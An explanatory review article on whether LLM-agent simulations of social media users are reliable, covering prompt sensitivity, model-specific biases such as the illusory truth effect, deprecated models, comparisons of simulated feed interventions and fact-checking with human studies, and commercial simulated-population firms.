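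The PIMMUR team's first test repeats a 2024 simulation of fake news by Liu and colleagues. The original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, by trusting information that fits their existing beliefs and doubting information that contradicts them. The PIMMUR team simulated 30 agents for 20 rounds. Two agents started with a fake story, and in each round every agent talked to three others and decided whether to believe it. By the end, an average of 56% of agents believed the story when the prompt included the confirmation-bias instruction, compared with 33% when it didn't.

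The results varied widely between runs. The team ran six stories three times each in both versions, and the standard deviation was 32 percentage points with the instruction and 18 without it. Some of this variation probably comes from the stories, since agents without the instruction quickly rejected false scientific claims, such as one about hurricanes at the equator. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 11.5 to 35.1 points for the 23-point drop. This fits a test that pairs the runs, but the methods section describes a test that treats them as unrelated, which would give roughly 6 to 41 points. Both intervals exclude zero, so the instruction made a difference under either test. When the team rephrased the prompts, the drop shrank to 16 points.

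In the second test, 15 agents pass a message along a chain, as in the game of telephone. The original prompt told them to relay it "as accurately as possible". When the PIMMUR team removed this phrase, the message lost its meaning faster. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same meaning as the original message, the extra loss was about 0.011 per retelling, which would add up to around 0.15 over the whole chain. The team ran 100 chains with each prompt, based on 20 messages.

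The team also told some agents to be as inaccurate as possible. The estimated difference between these chains and the ones without an instruction was 0.044, four times as large as the difference that reached significance. This estimate was much less certain, so the difference was not significant, but that doesn't show that the two kinds of chain behaved alike.

Both tests used versions of GPT-3.5. They show that the published results depended on an instruction, but because neither test compared its results with people, they can't show which version of the simulation is more realistic. People do have confirmation bias, so agents without it aren't necessarily better substitutes.

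### A bias that some models have

A researcher could leave a human bias out of the prompt and hope that the model shows it anyway. One such bias is the illusory truth effect, in which people tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before. It matters for simulated platforms because reposts show users the same claim repeatedly. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested whether four small models show this effect in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*.

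Each model played a social media user who read five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment, with separate trials for each quality. The researchers used 100 statements, placed each among ten different sets of posts, and collected 336,000 ratings. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for repeated statements than for new ones.

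| Rating | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | (−0.04) |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | (0.00) |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

Only Gemma clearly showed the human pattern, with a large increase in ratings that was strongest for truth. Qwen rated repeated statements higher on every measure, and its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings. Bouleimen and colleagues attribute this to familiarity in general. Llama's truth ratings rose very slightly, and GPT-5-nano's did not rise. In a simulation of rumours, each repost might therefore make a claim more credible to agents that run on Gemma but not to those that run on GPT-5-nano.

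The researchers also varied the temperature, which made no difference, and ran every trial three times, which gave almost identical ratings. But differences between the sets of surrounding posts in the feed accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, as much as differences between the statements themselves. Repeating identical runs with the same feed would therefore have made the results look more certain than they were.

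Bouleimen and colleagues suggest using Gemma to simulate misinformation because its pattern is closest to the human one. This is reasonable for studying the effects of the bias. But choosing a model for its bias builds that bias into the simulation, much as the instruction did in the fake-news study, so researchers can't treat the bias as a finding when it appears. Bouleimen and colleagues also had no human participants, so they couldn't check whether a one-point increase is the right size.

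### How much checking a claim needs

Ye's team wants researchers to do more checking when they make stronger claims. The May paper distinguishes three strengths:

| Type of claim | Example | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Camps can form under these conditions | The result does not come from a single prompt, random seed or model |
| Mechanism | Camps form because agents prefer to answer their own side | The result also survives changes of persona, memory, interaction rules, network and measurement |
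| Policy | A new way of ranking posts would reduce hostility | The most extensive checks, since people may act on the result |

Open-ended simulations and high-stakes subjects also call for more checks. To help researchers find what to vary, the team sorts design choices into three levels. The agent level covers the model, persona, beliefs and memory. The interaction level covers who acts when, what they can see and do, and any intervention such as a warning label. The system level covers the network, the ranking of posts, and the size and make-up of the population. A separate list covers choices that only affect presentation, such as layout, the order of instructions and agents' names.

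Before running the checks, the researcher writes down the claim, the changes to test and what would count as the claim surviving. If the result depends on a real social condition, such as how segregated the network is, the claim holds only under some conditions, but if it depends on the layout of the persona, the claim is about the program. By this standard, the team judges that GPT-5.2's stable cooperation depends on the implementation. In May, it judged that the echo chamber held only in sufficiently segregated networks. The October paper calls that result inconclusive because, without a clear criterion for an echo chamber, changes in strength don't settle whether one is present.

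Researchers can disagree about which choices are social conditions. Ye's team counts activity and feed length as implementation details, but real platforms differ in how often people post and how much they see. Someone who treats these as social conditions would draw a milder conclusion from the same numbers.

The team accepts that nobody can test everything. Its scheme has 13 dimensions, so changing one at a time takes 14 versions including the baseline, or 420 runs at 30 runs per version. Testing every combination of just two options per dimension would take 8,192 versions and about 246,000 runs. Changing one dimension at a time misses effects that only appear when two choices change together. The team advises starting with the choices closest to the claimed mechanism and trying several alternatives for each. Claims about language-model agents in general also need tests on several families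 of models.

### Other methods are sensitive too

Defenders of these simulations can reply that every method in social science is sensitive to design. In the bounded-confidence model, lowering the threshold from above 0.3 to 0.2 turns one cluster of opinions into two. The results of human experiments also depend on how researchers recruit participants and measure their answers. Ye's team agrees, but points out that other fields have developed routines for this. In a multiverse analysis, for example, researchers run every reasonable version of a statistical analysis and report how the results vary.

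Such routines are hard to apply to prompts. A threshold is a single number, so a researcher can test its whole range and find where the outcome changes, but nobody can list every reasonable way to describe a person. Even with the wording fixed, ten facts can be put in 3.6 million different orders. Similar prompts also don't reliably give similar results. GPT-5.2 cooperated 23% of the time with the bullet list and 97% with a table containing nearly the same information.

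Researchers could instead sample from the possible wordings of a prompt and report the spread of results across them, as they already do for random seeds. Running thirty wordings once each would show more about sensitivity to wording than running one prompt thirty times, which only measures variation between runs of that prompt.

Sensitivity to wording also has a different meaning in human experiments. If people cooperate less after reading a different description of a game, researchers have learned something about people, but if GPT-5.2 cooperates less because its persona has bullet points, they have learned something about the model instead.

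### Models that disappear

Anyone can still run the equations of the bounded-confidence model from 2000, but a company can change or withdraw a commercial language model. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI scheduled the model used in the PIMMUR fake-news test to shut down on 28 September 2026, 17 days after the date on the latest version of the PIMMUR paper. OpenAI also plans to shut down GPT-5-nano on 11 December 2026 and, on 14 January 2027, GPT-4o mini, which Gu and colleagues used in their comparison with real networks.

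The company's policy is to give at least six months' notice for most models, though its list shows only three months for GPT-4o mini. Some customers may be able to arrange longer access. The company retires fine-tuned versions along with the original model, and from 6 January 2027 customers can no longer train new ones through the self-service platform. This affects researchers who fine-tune models on real users' posts.

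Running the same prompts on a replacement model tests robustness, but it doesn't repeat the original experiment. In 2023, Griffin and colleagues found a clear illusory truth effect in OpenAI's text-davinci-003, while Bouleimen and colleagues found none in GPT-5-nano. The second experiment also had a different design, with statements placed in a social media feed. Running that design on text-davinci-003 would show whether the model or the design caused the difference, but OpenAI has withdrawn the model. Researchers can avoid this problem by using open-weight models such as Gemma and Llama, because they can store the model's files with their prompts and code and run the same version years later.

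## Do simulated trials of platform changes predict effects on people?

A simulation can give similar results after every change of prompt and model and still be wrong about people. The most direct check is to make the same change to a simulated platform and a real one and compare the effects. In one respect, this test is easier to pass than a test of how closely agents imitate users. If agents like three times as many posts as people do, both before and after the change, the error may cancel out. But agents still have to respond to the change as people would. Larooij and Törnberg tried six interventions on their simulated platform and compared the platform with known social patterns, but that comparison doesn't show whether the interventions would have the same effects on people.

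### Adding news to a feed

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting users to engage with reliable news. Their agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and each had a name, username, age, gender and education level. At each of 20 steps, an agent received a feed of 40 real posts from X and could like, comment on or repost any of them, or follow their authors. The researchers counted posts from 35 outlets, such as Reuters and NPR, as news.

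One group of agents saw unchanged feeds. For the others, the program replaced two or four random posts in each feed with news. In one version, it also moved the two added posts to first and third place, which Li and colleagues call upranking. In another, it showed them under the names of celebrities such as Taylor Swift and LeBron James, with a "Verified" label.

| Feed | News posts per feed | News actions per step | News as a share of all actions |
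|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.5 | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two added posts | 2.5 | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Two added posts, celebrity names | 2.5 | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Four added posts | 4.5 | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two added posts, upranked | 2.5 | 1.618 | 40.8% |

The last two columns are estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for age, gender and education. They cover 13,835 of the 15,000 agents the researchers generated, leaving out those that never acted. If each group started with 3,000 agents, the researchers dropped 18% of those with unchanged feeds and at most 6% of any other group. Dropping silent agents raises a group's average, so this difference probably made the changes look slightly less effective than they were.

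The large effect of upranking comes mostly from the model's tendency to react to the posts listed first. In the unchanged feeds, agents reacted to 85% of ordinary posts in first place but only 0.7% of those in eleventh place or lower. An ordinary post in first place received 0.99 actions on average, and a news post that the program had moved there received 1.15. Moving posts on another topic, such as gardening, to the top would probably have increased reactions to them nearly as much. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll, whereas the model receives all 40 posts in one prompt. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of the effect and suggest separating a post's place in the feed from its place in the prompt.

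The instructions may have affected the celebrity result by drawing agents' attention to celebrities' posts. They told agents that they might see posts from celebrities marked as verified.

### The comparison with YouTube users

Li and colleagues compared the added-news results with an experiment that Yu, Haroon and colleagues reported in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (2024). The participants were American adults who used YouTube more than once a week and installed a browser extension for a month. For some, the extension played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes during the second and third weeks, so that YouTube's algorithm would recommend more news. Others saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, and a control group saw no change. The analysis covers 1,188 people.

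Relative to the control group, the hidden videos increased news viewing by 1.01 videos per day of use and raised the share of news in what people watched by about 16 percentage points. The banner had no detectable effect.

The YouTube participants and the agents received different amounts of extra news, so Li and colleagues divided each effect by its dose. The dose is how much the share of news rose among the posts shown to agents or the videos shown to participants. The effect is how much the share of news rose among the agents' actions or the videos participants watched.

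| | YouTube users | Agents, two added posts | Agents, four added posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose (percentage points) | 11.99 | 4.93 | 9.86 |
| Effect (percentage points) | 16.29 | 6.55 | 10.98 |
| Effect divided by dose | 1.36 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

An agent that never read the posts would also produce a ratio fairly close to the real one. The added posts landed in random places, so an agent that reacted only to a post's position would give news the same share of its actions as news has of the feed, for a ratio of 1. For the YouTube dose, this content-blind agent predicts an effect of 12.0 points. The ratio from four added posts predicts 13.4, the ratio from two added posts predicts 15.9, and the real effect was 16.3. The four-post version is the fairer comparison because its dose is nearest to YouTube's, and its prediction is only 1.4 points closer to the real effect than the content-blind agent's.

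The match also depends on how the researchers calculated the YouTube dose. Yu and colleagues had reported that news made up 16.42% of recommendations with the hidden videos and 7.69% in the control group, a gap of 8.73 points. Using that gap as the dose would make the human ratio 1.87, well above both simulated ratios. Li and colleagues instead recalculated the dose for each user over the two weeks, to match how the original study measured watching. That is sensible, but two of the researchers had worked on both studies and knew the human result.

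Watching a video also differs from liking, reposting or commenting on a post, since people watch many videos they would never share. On YouTube, watching news leads to more news recommendations, so the effect could build over two weeks, whereas the simulation drew a new random feed at every step. The two ratios could therefore be similar for different reasons. Li and colleagues describe the comparison as initial evidence. It covers only the added posts, and they knew of no comparable human study of upranking or celebrity names.

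### Agents that never met

The agents in this trial saw how many comments a post had but couldn't read any of them, including each other's. They couldn't write new posts, and every feed came from a fixed pool of real ones. Following an account didn't bring more of its posts into the feed.

The best comparison with people so far therefore tests only how agents react to human text. The agents' posts and ties didn't shape each other, so the trial can't show whether small errors grow when agents respond to one another, or whether a change to the feed would alter who follows whom. OASIS, the software used in the trial, supports interaction between agents, but Li and colleagues left that interaction out because they wanted to study reactions to the feed.

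### Fact-checking in MOSAIC

*MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) tests ways of limiting false news in a simulation where agents have more influence on each other. The agents can follow one another, and in some versions they write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes.

Liu and colleagues first compared agents with people. They surveyed 204 Americans about their backgrounds, values and habits, and turned each person's answers into a persona for GPT-4o. The people and agents then reacted to the same 30 posts. On average, the people gave 2.17 more likes and 0.80 more shares per post than the agents, while the agents wrote 1.87 more comments. Only the difference in shares was statistically significant, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents realistically simulate individual reactions.

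That conclusion is too strong. The researchers used a statistical test for unrelated samples, although both groups saw the same posts. A test that compared the groups post by post would probably have detected smaller differences. The averages also don't show whether each agent liked the same posts as the person it represented. This part of the study included no fact-checking, so it can't show whether agents respond to it as people do.

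The fact-checking trials started with 50 agents and ran for 40 steps. About a tenth of the news posts were false, according to NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Liu and colleagues compared no fact-checking with three strategies:

- With community notes, agents add notes to posts and rate the notes of others, as users do on X.
- With third-party checking, a separate language model reviews popular or reported posts and removes those it is at least 90% confident are false.
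- The hybrid combines the two, and the checker needs only 70% confidence to remove a post that has community notes.

Liu and colleagues report that all three strategies suppressed false news and increased engagement with true news. Their totals support only the claim about true news. The table gives the total number of likes, shares and comments on false posts, with their proportion of all such reactions in brackets. For GPT-4o, third-party checking refers to the version that reviews five posts per step without web search, the same version the other two models used.

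| Model | No fact-checking | Community notes | Third-party | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 (3.4%) | 35 (3.0%) | 374 (5.1%) | 249 (3.4%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 149 (2.3%) | 125 (1.3%) | 736 (4.8%) | 395 (2.9%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 (3.3%) | 0 (0%) | 349 (2.5%) | 12 (0.1%) |

Third-party checking increased reactions to false posts with all three models, and it increased false posts' share of reactions with two of them. Some of these reactions may be critical comments, but GPT-4o's agents shared false posts 31 times with third-party checking and only twice without any checking. Community notes lowered false posts' share of reactions with all three models.

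In the third-party trial with Claude, reactions to true posts rose from 1,120 to 13,508 even though the checker correctly identified none of the false posts. Removing false posts therefore can't explain all of the extra engagement with true news. Liu and colleagues suggest that agents stay silent when they are unsure whether a post is true, and that fact-checking reassures them. The prompts are another possible cause, because when fact-checking is on, they tell agents to pay more attention to possible misinformation. The totals also have no measure of variation between repeated runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

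### False news that doesn't spread

Without fact-checking, false posts in MOSAIC attracted far fewer reactions than true ones. With GPT-4o, false posts received 0.24 reactions on average and true posts 0.77, and the gap was wider with the other two models. By contrast, Vosoughi, Roy and Aral found in 2018 that false news spread faster and further than true news among people on Twitter.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations: agents may pass over claims for which the model's confidence is low, and companies train their models to avoid spreading harmful content. The choice of articles may also contribute. The true posts came from popular, mostly non-political news stories, while the false ones came from a database of misinformation, so the two sets probably differed in subject and style as well as truth. Counting reactions is also a cruder measure than tracking how fast and how far a story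 spreads.

Even so, the finding is a reason for caution about testing measures against misinformation on agents. If agents already avoid false stories, a warning label can prevent little, and the simulation may understate its benefit. The simulation may also miss side effects. Liu and colleagues cite research in which warnings on some false headlines made people trust headlines without warnings more, which can include false stories that the checkers missed.

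### Simulated populations for sale

Companies already sell simulated populations to businesses that want to test products and messages. The best funded include Simile, whose chief executive, Joon Sung Park, led the work on *Generative Agents*. According to The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), Simile raised $200 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2 billion, and its clients include the pharmacy chain CVS and the consulting group Deloitte. Park told the newspaper that clients can "test out countless interventions". Simile says on its website that its simulations show how and why customers, employees or whole populations respond to change.

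Simile says its answers are 85% to 99% accurate, depending on the group, but these are the company's own figures (The Next Web, 2026). Gallup is testing the method independently with agents built from interviews with about 1,000 members of its survey panel. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter report that early results for the general population were close enough to justify further work, particularly on topics the interviews had covered. They had not yet published detailed results, and Gallup will not use simulated answers in its published estimates of public opinion.

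*Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery* compared office workers' judgments of ideas for new AI products with those of agents built from interviews with the workers. The agents approximated the overall spread of answers but failed to reproduce those of the particular people they represented. Such individual errors may be acceptable when choosing between product ideas, but they matter more on a simulated platform, where the result can depend on which users are stubborn and who is connected to them.

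Aaru, a rival founded in 2024, has published a more detailed test. The accounting firm EY had surveyed 3,600 wealthy investors in more than 30 markets, and Aaru simulated the survey without seeing the results. Across 53 questions, the median Spearman correlation between simulated and real answers was 0.90, and the average difference was 7.1 percentage points. Spearman correlation compares only how the answers rank. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% among three options and agents split 40%, 35% and 25%, the correlation is 1, although the average error is 13 points.

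Aaru also counts some of the simulation's disagreements with the survey as successes. In the survey, 82% of heirs said they would keep their parents' financial adviser, compared with 43% in the simulation. Aaru cites industry studies in which only 20% to 30% do, so the simulation was closer to real behaviour than the survey. This may be an advantage, since people often mispredict what they will do. But if Aaru treats both agreement and disagreement with the survey as evidence for the simulation, it needs data on behaviour for every question where the two differ, not only those where the simulation proved closer. Aaru also doesn't report how well the previous year's answers predicted the new ones, which would be a useful comparison because EY runs the study every year.

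Roytburg (2026) writes in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients* that Aaru's simulation of New York's mayoral primary came within 2,000 votes of the result. One close forecast is hard to interpret without a list of all the company's forecasts. Co-founder Ned Koh did not disclose how the system works but acknowledged that it had failed to predict the behaviour of individuals such as Donald Trump.

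These published tests concern answers to surveys and the outcome of an election, not users who read and answer each other.

### Designing a fair test

Li and colleagues propose running the simulation before the experiment with people, which would be a stronger test than their own comparison. If the researchers also register their predictions publicly, as Anthis and colleagues recommend, they should include the model version, prompts, number of runs and exact outcome measure, so that they can't adjust the dose or choose a flattering measure later. The agents should not have web search, in case early results appear online.

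The prediction also has to beat simple alternatives that need no language model:

- The change has no effect.
- Users react to a post's position and ignore its content.
- The effect equals the average effect of similar changes in earlier experiments with people.

Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* shows why such a comparison matters. In 14 races, simulated survey answers missed the margin between the two parties by a typical 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for an average of ordinary polls available on the same day. Both figures give extra weight to large misses. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, but anyone can check the margins against the official count.

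Finding that upranking works best in people's feeds would be weak evidence for the simulation, because the same result would follow from the content-blind alternative. Li and colleagues' celebrity result offers a better test. When the same posts appeared under celebrities' names instead of news outlets' names, simulated reposts rose from 0.037 to 0.100 per step, but likes rose only from 0.092 to 0.098. Neither a post's position nor the number of news posts would produce that pattern, so finding it among people would be good evidence for the simulation.

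The test should also include changes that people ignore. All of Li and colleagues' changes increased engagement with news, and a simulation in which every change works can't help a platform discard bad ideas. A banner like YouTube's would be a good candidate, since a model trained to follow instructions might respond to a reminder that people overlook. Researchers would need a new banner or a different platform, because the YouTube banner's failure is already public. One successful prediction still wouldn't meet the standard Ye's team sets for policy claims.

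Testing a coupled simulation also requires a different kind of human experiment. Suppose Ana gets a new feed that shows her more news, and Ben keeps the old one. If Ana reposts the news and Ben follows her, Ben's feed changes too, and the difference between them understates the effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the new feed to whole communities, such as separate Mastodon servers, and comparing them with communities that keep the old one. They could then measure reciprocity, modularity and the inequality of followings as well as individual reactions. But 20 communities with each feed provide only 40 independent cases, even if they have thousands of users. Before registering a prediction, researchers should therefore use simulations or past data to estimate the smallest effect the trial could detect.
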